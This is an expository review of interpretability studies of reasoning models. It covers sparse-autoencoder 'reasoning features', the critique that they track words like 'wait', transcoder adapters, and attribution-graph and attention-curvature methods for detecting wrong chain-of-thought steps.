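Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. They first compared R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems. From the words and phrases R1 used more often, they chose ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

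They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, using ordinary chats and R1's solutions in equal parts. To rank the features, they defined a ReasonScore. Let $\mu_i^+$ be the average activation of feature $i$ near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and let $\mu_i^-$ be its average everywhere else. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+}\, H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^-}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\ln 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r) \ln p_i(r)$$

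where $p_i(r)$ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs near word $r$. The two fractions compare the feature's share of all activity near the words with its share elsewhere. The factor $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.2% of the activity near the ten words and 0.05% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, it scores 0.0015. If it responds only to "wait" and "but", and equally to both, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.0004. If it responds only to "wait", the score is −0.0005. The formula therefore screens out features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects a style in which all ten words are common can still score high. A feature for multiplying two numbers can score high only if the model multiplies near these words.

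Galichin and colleagues read the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, or reflection on earlier steps. GPT-4o also labelled these features by comparing the model's outputs at different steering strengths, and its labels did not always match the researchers' interpretations. For example, the researchers present feature 61104 as an example of uncertainty, but GPT-4o put it in a group for elaborating on concepts.

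### Steering results on mathematical problems

To steer the model, the researchers added a feature's direction to the activation at twice the feature's highest recorded strength. They tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and selected the nine that raised accuracy most, plus one that shortened the solutions. They then tested these ten on MATH-500 again, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and on a set of science questions. The mathematical results they report for seven of the ten are:

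| Feature strengthened | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 14,000 | 95.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 12,800 | 94.2% | 4,200 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 14,000 | 94.2% | 4,200 |
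| 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |

The paper's abstract reports that steering raised performance by 2.2% and made solutions 20.5% longer, but these two MATH-500 figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and length by about 5%, while steering feature 16778 raised length by 20.5% and accuracy by 0.8 points. The largest gain on AIME came from feature 61104, which made solutions slightly shorter. These results therefore don't support the simple explanation that the features help by making the model think for longer.

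The gains are small. An increase of 2.2 points on MATH-500 is 11 problems out of 500, and the AIME gains range from one problem to four. The researchers also chose features by their scores on MATH-500 and then tested them on the same problems, which favours features that happen to suit those problems. They didn't use AIME to choose features, and all seven improved scores there, which is more encouraging. But they don't report steering with random features at the same strength, so the improvement may not be specific to features with a high ReasonScore.

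Longer solutions can also contain more checking without any new mathematics. When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", the unsteered model counted once and answered three. The steered model also answered three, but only after spelling the word out repeatedly and expressing doubt about its count several times.

### Whether the original Llama model has these features

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features exist before a model learns to reason at length. They trained an SAE on the original Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary web text, then continued training it after switching the model, the text, or both. They counted a feature as present if a direction in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

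None of the 46 features was present at the start, and none appeared when the researchers switched only the model. When they switched only the text to R1's solutions, 4% of the features appeared. When they switched both, 60% appeared if they changed the text first, and 51% if they changed the model first. The researchers conclude that the features come from training for reasoning.

The zero for the reasoning model on web text is unsurprising, because an SAE is unlikely to learn features for R1's style from text that rarely contains it. The 4% is better evidence, since the original model was given the same solutions. But the comparison only tests whether feature directions match, so a feature that keeps its meaning but changes direction during training would count as absent, as the researchers acknowledge. About 40% of the features also failed to reappear even with the right model and the right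 text, so the method misses many features that are present.

### Why an SAE might favour words over reasoning

The main challenge to this work came in January 2026 from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) lists the study as an ICML 2026 paper under another of its titles, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

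Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty pushes SAEs towards word cues. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue that accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between solutions, including their wording and how they divide a problem into steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over $k-1$ directions perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other.

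Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary with one feature for each direction. With the squared-error loss and a penalty of $\lambda$ on the size of the code, the best code moves every value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller values to exactly zero. For the part that varies, the expected squared length that survives is at most

$$b^2 \cdot \frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

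where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.4, so that every value moves 0.2 towards zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If $g$ is spread over four directions, its typical value in each is 0.5, and about half of its squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical value is 0.1 and about 1% survives. The SAE's code then contains almost nothing except the cue, although the original activation contained just as much of $g$. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values.

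The proof assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions and has no stable direction of its own. If the model had a single direction for "the last step needs checking", the SAE would preserve it as easily as it preserves one for a word. The argument therefore doesn't apply to features such as "ends in 6", which are stable and simple. Ma and colleagues use it only as a reason to test the features, and most of their evidence comes from those tests.

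### Inserting words and paraphrasing solutions

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. Galichin and colleagues had trained one of the SAEs. For each combination, Ma and colleagues recorded every feature's highest activation in 64-token passages from written solutions or ordinary web text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation) and kept the top 100.

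They then found the words and short phrases that most activated each feature and inserted a few into the ordinary text, such as three single words or one three-word phrase. If a feature represents reasoning, adding "wait" to a passage about something else should hardly change its activation.

In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, with both extremes on a dataset of 1,000 hard mathematical problems with solutions. For the SAE of Galichin and colleagues, 77 of the 100 features responded on this dataset and 59 on a dataset of general questions. These counts include effects as weak as $d = 0.2$, and each feature's score is its strongest result across several ways of inserting words. On the mathematical dataset, 46 of the 77 features showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8).

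The features that did not respond faced a harder test. Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the texts and tokens that activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- ordinary text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, which counted if it raised the feature to more than half of its highest activation on the original solutions
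- paraphrases of those solutions with the same reasoning in different words, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum

One example of the first kind is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". Gemini had up to ten rounds to revise its examples and could stop once it had three of each kind. It then judged the feature on all the evidence.

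None of the 248 features tested in this way passed. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to language or style. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

### What a feature would have to do to pass

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text. It must not activate just because a text contains phrases that sound like reasoning. It must stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style.

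These conditions are sensible for a feature labeled "reflection", but they test what kind of text activates the feature, not what the model computes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6 + 9 feature would probably fail them because it was active in the *Polymer* citation, which contains no written reasoning, even though the model used the feature there to calculate the year.

The word test has a similar ambiguity. After reading "Wait" in an unrelated passage, a model may well expect a correction, because one often follows that word. A feature that represents this expectation would then be right to activate but would still fail the test. The paraphrase results are harder to explain away. If a solution keeps its reasoning but the feature's activation almost disappears, the feature can't be necessary for representing that reasoning, provided that Gemini really preserved it.

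The tests also don't cover exactly the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues proposed. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but selected features by Cohen's $d$, so they may have missed some of them. Features with a high ReasonScore would probably do no better on these tests, because the score is higher for features that are active near particular words.

Ma and colleagues also did not repeat the steering experiment. They steered a different model, Gemma-3-12B, with its three highest-ranked features on the mathematical dataset. Accuracy on AIME fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and to 10.0% with another, and stayed the same with the third. On the science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal in the abstract, which understates the drops in accuracy from the first two features. They don't regard steering as decisive, because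 a feature that only makes the model write "wait" could improve its answers by giving it another chance to check its work.

Galichin and colleagues published their study in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, two months after this criticism, and the abstract repeats the original claims. Their best defence is an experiment from the paper itself, which they ran to check that the ten words are more than superficial markers. They prevented the model from writing the words in its solutions:

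| Words banned | AIME accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% |
| The ten reasoning words | 20.0% | 86.6% |
| Ten random words (average of ten sets) | 48.6% | 89.4% |

With the words banned, the model failed ten of the 16 AIME problems it had solved before, so the words clearly matter there. On MATH-500, banning random words instead caused a drop in accuracy more than half as large. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives identical baselines for this experiment and for steering, although it describes the first as accuracy on single answers and the second as a majority vote over four. A single-answer baseline would exaggerate the benefit of steering, while a majority-vote baseline would exaggerate the damage from banning words.

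Even a large effect would not establish what the features represent. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so writing "alternatively" can lead it to a better method even if no feature active near that word represents that method.

Ma and colleagues don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model spreads over many features. Their results are a reason not to give a single feature a label like "reflection" based on the texts that activate it.

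### What training for long solutions changes

Instead of searching a finished model for reasoning features, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated what the training had changed. Their February 2026 preprint compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. At each layer, they kept the original model's MLP and trained a transcoder $T$ to supply the difference:

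$$\text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

They call $T$ a transcoder adapter. The adapters have about 229,000 features in total across 28 layers. In the version studied most closely, an average of 1.4 features were active per layer and token. Everything outside the MLPs, including attention, came from the reasoning model.

The adapters reproduce the reasoning model much better than the substituted models in most transcoder work reproduce their originals. With the adapters, the model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9 to 14% of tokens, depending on how many features were active. Without them, it differed on 28.5%, and the model wrote short answers with little sign of long reasoning. The adapters made its solutions as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gain from the training.

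Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of the features by the texts that activate them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% seemed related to behaviours typical of reasoning models. This suggests the training changed how the model handles technical subjects at least as much as it taught it to reconsider. But the classification again relies on texts, so a feature for a mathematical step could be in any of the three groups.

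### "Wait" after a correct answer

The most revealing case in the preprint is a problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$, and

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

so $b + 7$ must divide 56. With $b > 9$, this leaves 21 and 49, which add up to 70. After about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters correctly wrote that the sum is 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait".

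Hu and colleagues computed an attribution graph for this token. The largest contributions came from features that directly raise the scores of words such as "wait". Some of the input to these features came from features active only on the formatting tokens around the user's question, and the rest came mostly from the original model's processing of the text. Earlier words of hesitation in the solution also contributed. The proposed answer, 70, did not contribute meaningfully, and the researchers saw no adapter features for verification or uncertainty. Graphs for "Wait" in other places looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

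This is good evidence that the model did not write "Wait" because it had found something wrong with 70, but weaker evidence that the model never checks its work. The graph shows adapter features and treats the original MLPs only as paths between them, so a check that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already perform would not appear as a feature. The adapters also don't explain changes to attention.

In the graph, two kinds of feature appeared to control hesitation, and interventions supported this. Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond to the formatting. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of solutions. Removing or adding 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

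Removing features that promote "wait" makes the word rarer, which the researchers note is unsurprising. Adding the features to the model without adapters is a better test. The formatting features alone raised the frequency of "wait" from almost zero to 0.2 per thousand tokens, and the word-promoting features alone raised it to 1.5. Adding both groups raised it to 8.2, so they work together, as the graph indicated.

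Removing both groups left accuracy unchanged on MATH-500, on a set of problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and on the science questions. On the harder 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. This suggests that much of the hesitation is unnecessary on easier problems but may help on harder ones. The ban on ten words reduced accuracy more, but it was applied to a different model and also covered words like "therefore", which can introduce a conclusion. A ban also does not change whatever inside the model promotes those words.

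The graph also complicates the claim that reasoning features are new, because the features that promote "wait" depend mainly on representations from the original model. Hu and colleagues take this as support for the view in the title of an earlier paper, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). Training may therefore have taught the model to respond in a new way to information it already had, which would be consistent with Galichin and colleagues finding few matching directions in the original model.

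### Features that change the length and features that change the mathematics

Counting words like "wait" is a common way to measure how often a model reconsiders. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* reports that counts of "wait" and "hmm" are an acceptable substitute for judgements by people and GPT-4o. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) selects features by their estimated effect on "wait" and then steers them.

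In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that such counts are less reliable once an intervention has damaged the same distilled Qwen model. They trained one SAE on the model's long solutions and another on answers it gave without long solutions, then suppressed the first SAE's three most active features while the model solved mathematical problems. Suppressing feature 28634 made the output more than five times as long and added about 34 expressions such as "wait" and "let me" per thousand tokens. But the text was repetitive, and the model never put its final answer in the required box. Judged by its length and the number of these expressions, the output contained more reasoning, but the model had largely stopped making progress.

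Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and its mathematical formatting are closely coupled, because suppressing any of the three features also removed much of the mathematical notation. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because these features were the most active in the SAE and suppressing them might disrupt almost any kind of writing. The researchers report no accuracy under suppression, and without a comparison with other highly active features, the experiment can't show that the damage is specific to reasoning.

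The other feature they examined closely, 4416, was active on expressions like "Let's see" but also in the middle of calculations, as in "8.98 squared is approximately 80.640". They call it a reasoning monitor. When they suppressed it, the model expressed reconsideration less often, and its output again became several times longer. These results don't show whether the feature contributes to squaring 8.98. Testing that would require measuring how suppression affects the number the model writes.

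An example from the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to a mathematical step. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the first SAEs for this model, trained by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. When R1 had to multiply 1024 by 2, strengthening a feature labelled "Division" made it treat the problem as a division. Strengthening another feature, labelled "Answer Quickly", shortened its reasoning about the meaning of life.

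Even the "Division" feature may only change how the model reads the question, while other features carry out the division. Goodfire describes its steering experiments as early and not yet systematic. With some features, moderate steering changed R1's behaviour, stronger steering restored the original behaviour, and still stronger steering made the output incoherent. A steering experiment on a reasoning model may therefore fail only because the strength was wrong.

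Researchers can predict the specific wrong result of replacing a feature that carries out a step, as they could with Haiku's 6 + 9 feature, but not of replacing one that merely prolongs a solution. A feature for checking should depend on whether there is something to correct, which researchers could test with a minimal pair. In the problem about bases, they could change the proposed sum from 70 to 71 and see whether the feature becomes more active before "Wait". There is little reason to expect a difference in the hesitation features, since the 70 hardly affected them in the graph for that problem.

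## Telling correct from incorrect steps by their attribution graphs

Researchers can test whether the attribution graph of a wrong step differs as a whole from that of a correct one, rather than looking for a single feature that marks mistakes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tried this with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (first posted in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026). They conclude that wrong steps leave "structural fingerprints" in the graph, which differ between kinds of task.

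### From a written step to a list of numbers

Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLPs, with 131,072 features per layer and at most 128 active per token. They had the model write solutions, split the solutions into steps, and traced one attribution graph for each step, starting from the model's prediction at the step's last token. They then pruned each graph to its most influential parts.

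Because each graph has different nodes, a classifier can't compare them directly. The researchers therefore reduced every graph to the same list of properties:

- overall statistics, such as the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, and the probability and entropy (spread) of the model's next-token predictions
- node statistics, such as how strongly the features are active, how much influence comes from error nodes, and how many features are in each layer
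- connection statistics, such as the weights of the edges, the density of the graph, and how far the output is from the nearest input token

Density is the share of possible edges that the graph contains. For a graph with nodes $V$ and edges $E$,

$$\rho = \frac{|E|}{|V|\,(|V|-1)}$$

Another connection statistic, betweenness, measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. For example, if two input tokens feed the same feature, and that feature feeds two possible outputs, the graph has five nodes and four edges, so its density is 4/20 = 0.2. All four paths from an input to an output run through the feature, so its betweenness is 4. Every other node has a betweenness of 0.

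None of these properties shows what a feature represents. They would stay the same if a multiplication feature replaced an addition feature with the same activation and connections. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later classifiers could use the features' meanings.

The classifier is a gradient-boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. It takes the list for one step and estimates how likely the step is to be wrong.

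### How the steps got their labels

Two of the three datasets are synthetic. One contains arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers and 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators, and the other contains logical expressions such as "(True or False) and True". The third is the GSM8K test set.

For the synthetic tasks, the researchers labelled each step as correct or incorrect in two ways and kept it only if the labels agreed. The first label came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For the second, the researchers prompted the solving model to write what remained of the expression after the step, and a program checked whether the expression's value had changed. For example, after the step 3 + 5 = 8 in (3 + 5) × 2, the model should write 8 × 2, which still equals 16. GSM8K steps had only the label from Llama.

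A later step can be a correct calculation from a wrong number, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step. This left the following data:

| Dataset | Steps | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% |

Requiring both labels to agree probably removed most of the arithmetic errors. The model's final-answer accuracy fell from 95% with three operators to 53% with ten, which means about 9,250 wrong answers over 40,000 expressions, but the dataset contains only about 1,900 incorrect steps. Zhao and colleagues note that the filter is more likely to remove ambiguous errors, so the remaining cases may be easier to classify than those in ordinary use.

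The GSM8K labels look noisy. If the researchers kept at most one wrong step per solution, the 6.6% amounts to about 577 solutions with a mistake. But the model answered 76% of the 1,319 test problems correctly, leaving only about 320 wrong answers. A solution can recover from a wrong step, but a gap this large suggests that the judge also marked correct steps as wrong. Four of the researchers checked about 700 synthetic steps by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement), though it can be misleadingly low when one label is rare.

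### How well the classifier finds errors

Zhao and colleagues report three metrics, all as percentages. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50. AUPR summarises the share of flagged steps that are wrong as the classifier flags more steps. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of all steps that are wrong, which is 1.2 for arithmetic and 6.6 for GSM8K. FPR@95 is the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones, so lower is better.

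The baselines used either the model's output probabilities or its activations. The strongest on AUROC for arithmetic and GSM8K was an energy score, which combines the logits of all possible next tokens into one number. The table shows the best baseline for each metric separately:

| Task and method | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, graph classifier | 92.5 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| Arithmetic, best baseline | 76.5 | 5.6 | 63.3 |
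| Logic, graph classifier | 75.9 | 1.0 | 79.2 |
| Logic, best baseline | 58.8 | 0.4 | 88.4 |
| GSM8K, graph classifier | 70.2 | 14.3 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K, best baseline | 62.6 | 10.8 | 86.3 |

The graph classifier performs best in every comparison, but its lead is much smaller on GSM8K than on arithmetic. If 66 of 1,000 GSM8K steps are wrong, the classifier would also flag about 744 correct steps in order to catch 63 of the wrong ones. Only 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, barely more than the 6.6% among all steps.

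A logistic regression on the same properties did better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 73.8, so a simple classifier can pick up the signal there. On arithmetic, a random forest, another tree-based classifier, raised AUPR from 28.9 to 43.7.

The comparison with ordinary probes is less convincing. Probes trained on the average activation over a step scored between 53 and 56, close to chance. On GSM8K and the logic task, they did best at layer 0, the token embeddings, where the model has not yet computed anything. Perhaps averaging over the step obscured useful information, although probes on the last token did slightly worse. The graph classifier also has an advantage because its inputs include the output probability and entropy, which are also used as baselines.

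The classifier relies more on how many features are active, how strongly, and in which layers than on how they connect. Removing all the connection statistics lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3.

### Transfer between tasks

If errors had a common internal sign, a classifier trained on one task should also find errors in another. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination and also trained one classifier on all three tasks. These are the AUROC scores:

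| Trained on | Arithmetic | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 61.6 | 57.0 |
| Logic | 69.6 | 75.9 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| All three | 90.5 | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline, AUROC | 76.5 | 58.8 | 62.6 |

The classifiers beat the best baseline on a new task only when they were trained on arithmetic and tested on logic. Between GSM8K and logic, they did worse than guessing, so what predicts an error in one task weakly predicts a correct step in the other. Even arithmetic and GSM8K, which both involve calculation, transferred poorly. The combined classifier nearly matched the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K but scored more than ten points lower on logic. Because it was trained on all three tasks, its results don't point to a common sign of error either.

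Zhao and colleagues infer that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. A simpler explanation is that the ranges of the properties differ between datasets. A decision tree may learn that steps with more than a certain number of active features are often wrong, but that threshold doesn't carry over to longer or shorter texts. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out a general sign of error. One way to check for such a sign would be to rescale the properties within each dataset before testing the transfer.

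Transfer was also weak when the underlying tasks were the same. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026 preprint), which shares an author with the mathematical study, applied the method to lines of code written by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The programming tasks were equivalent in Python, Java and C++. Classifiers scored 80, 68 and 72 on the language they were trained on, but between 53 and 62 on the others. A score of 53 is hardly better than guessing, although the preprint calls the generalisation robust because it beats a baseline that uses the model's confidence.

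### Wrong steps and difficult steps

Like a single feature, the classifier could predict errors just by recognising difficult steps. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 arithmetic steps are hard, and all 120 errors are among them. A classifier that recognises hard steps, but can't tell which of them are wrong, gives every hard step the same high score. A wrong step then beats the 9,000 easy steps and ties with the 880 hard steps that are correct, so

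$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{9000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 880}{9880} \approx 0.96$$

This is higher than the graph classifier's score, although the imagined classifier knows nothing about correctness.

Zhao and colleagues' plots of the properties would look much the same if this were happening. Wrong steps lie within the range of correct ones, but one region contains only correct steps. The researchers call it a "zone of computational integrity", but it could simply contain the easy steps.

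Some steps are especially easy to classify because the judge had instructions to mark introductory phrases in GSM8K solutions, such as "Let's solve this step by step", as correct. A classifier can rank these phrases as less likely to be wrong than real calculations just by detecting that they contain no calculation.

Text length is a further problem. Zhao and colleagues' conference poster gives effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) for the differences between correct and incorrect steps in five properties on GSM8K. The largest, 0.86, is for the total number of active features, which ranges from about 0.5 to 2 million. The transcoders allow 128 features at each of 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, so these totals correspond to about 120 to 490 tokens. The total may therefore measure little more than how much text precedes the end of the step.

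The researchers controlled for difficulty mainly by testing arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. The graph classifier outperformed the baselines at each level, so the number of operators can't explain the whole result. But steps in the same expression also differ in difficulty. In one expression with seven operators, the model multiplies −9 by 54 and then adds −4 to the result. The multiplication is harder than the addition.

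A more informative result comes from tracing the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model has written any of the step in question:

| Position of the graph | Arithmetic AUROC | Logic AUROC | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 86.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| After the step | 92.5 | 75.9 | 70.2 |

On GSM8K, the graph predicted an error as well before the model made it as after, so something must already have made an error likely, such as a hard problem or a wrong plan. On the synthetic tasks, the graph predicted errors better once the step was complete, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the trace of the faulty computation. But by then the model has also written the operation and the numbers, so the graph can reflect how hard the step is as well as whether it is wrong.

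Even the later graph doesn't directly trace the faulty calculation. At the end of "7 × 14 = 98", it traces the model's prediction of the next token, which may be a line break. The features that led to 98 appear only if they also influence that prediction.

The missing control is a classifier trained only on simple facts about each step, such as its position, its length, its operation and the size of its numbers. If a classifier trained on the graph properties did better, the graphs would contain information beyond those facts. A better comparison would use repeated attempts at the same expression, some with the right next step and some with a wrong one, so that both groups were equally difficult.

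Controlling for problem difficulty and solution length matters in related work. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that most studies predicting success from internal signals don't control for problem difficulty, which a probe can estimate from activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped distinguish two answers to the same question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues found no single probe that located the decisive wrong step in long solutions better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

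The labels in *CodeCircuit* make this problem worse. Once a line violated the task's requirements, the judge had to mark every later line as wrong too, so late lines were more likely to count as errors. The classifier's AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. *CodeCircuit* attributes the rise to richer internal information, but line position could explain at least part of it.

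### Two steps corrected by changing a feature

To test whether the graphs show causes of errors, Zhao and colleagues used them to choose features to change. In their main example, the model had to evaluate

$$7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$$

The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14. Next it should have added 7 to get 21, but it multiplied 7 by 14 and wrote 98. It then added the remaining 7 and answered 105 instead of 147.

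The classifier flagged the second step, and the properties that mattered most to the classification indicated an unusually strong activation in a late layer. The researchers used the graph to trace this activation to feature 91814, a last-layer feature they associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the error and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 × 21 = 147.

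In the other example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then wrote −1 − 41 = −42, as if the minus sign meant subtracting from −1. This time, the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature just before the wrong step. The model then wrote −1 × 41 = −41, which is correct.

These are the only two corrections in the paper. Zhao and colleagues call them a proof of concept and don't report how many other attempts failed, or whether changing random features ever corrected an error. *CodeCircuit* shows one more correction, in a search program. The model had written "high = mid", which can make the search loop forever. After the researchers suppressed a feature they associated with "greedy matching", the model wrote "high = mid − 1".

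Both mathematical errors concern which operation to perform. The model calculated 7 × 14 correctly but should not have multiplied yet. The wrong step begins with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". No layers follow the last one, so suppressing a feature there may only have made "Multiply" less likely as the next word. Comparing the result with what the model writes when "Multiply" is blocked at the same point would show whether the intervention did anything more.

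The experiments also don't test whether the fingerprints the classifier uses, such as a graph's density or number of nodes, make a step correct or incorrect. The researchers instead changed features whose meaning they understood, and used their knowledge of the right next step to choose the direction of each change. One correction required weakening a multiplication feature and the other required strengthening one, so the strength of such a feature can't indicate an error unless one knows what the step should do.

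### The cost, and a cheaper graph built from attention

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a research tool because it takes orders of magnitude more computation than simpler checks. They don't report the time per step, but a graph can have up to 4,096 feature nodes, which the software processes 16 at a time. Each solution step can therefore require up to 256 backward passes, which run through the network in reverse. Training the transcoders also took 32 H200 processors.

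*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, preprint, October 2026) uses a graph that takes much less compute to build. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, and its edges show how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, averaged over the attention heads in a layer. It needs no transcoders, and it covers the attention patterns, which attribution graphs hold fixed. But it doesn't show which features the model moved between tokens.

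From this graph, the researchers calculate a number called the directed Forman curvature for every edge. If $a_e$ is the attention on edge $e$, its weight is $w_e = -\log a_e$, so weak attention gives a large weight. For an edge from token $v_1$ to token $v_2$, the curvature is

$$F(v_1, v_2) = 2 - \sqrt{w_e}\left(\sum_{e' \text{ into } v_1} \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{e'}}} + \sum_{e' \text{ out of } v_2} \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{e'}}}\right)$$

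A strongly negative curvature can mean that the connection is weak compared with those on either side of it, like a bottleneck. The researchers summarised the curvatures in each layer by their minimum, quartiles and maximum, and added these to the inputs of four existing verifiers.

The solutions come from ProcessBench, a collection in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. The sample has 1,994 solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. The verifier's score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing, and the share of wrong solutions in which the first step it flags is the one the experts marked. A verifier with rates of 50% and 27% scores 0.35.

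| Verifier's input | Without curvature | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral statistics from the attention graph | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Activation at the last token, linear classifier | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Activation at the last token, small network | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| Activations at every token (ReProbe) | 0.293 | 0.347 |

The gain for the small network is not statistically significant. For ReProbe, simpler summaries of the attention weights raised the score only to 0.307 and 0.310, so the curvature seems to help more than they do, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that difference for significance.

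The closest overlap with Zhao and colleagues' work is the set of 61 GSM8K solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, on which curvature raised ReProbe's score from 0.22 to 0.30 and the spectral verifier's from 0.39 to 0.44. These scores can't be compared with the graph classifier's AUROC of 70, which doesn't measure how often the first flagged step would be the first wrong one. Comparing the methods would require running both on the same solutions with the same human labels.

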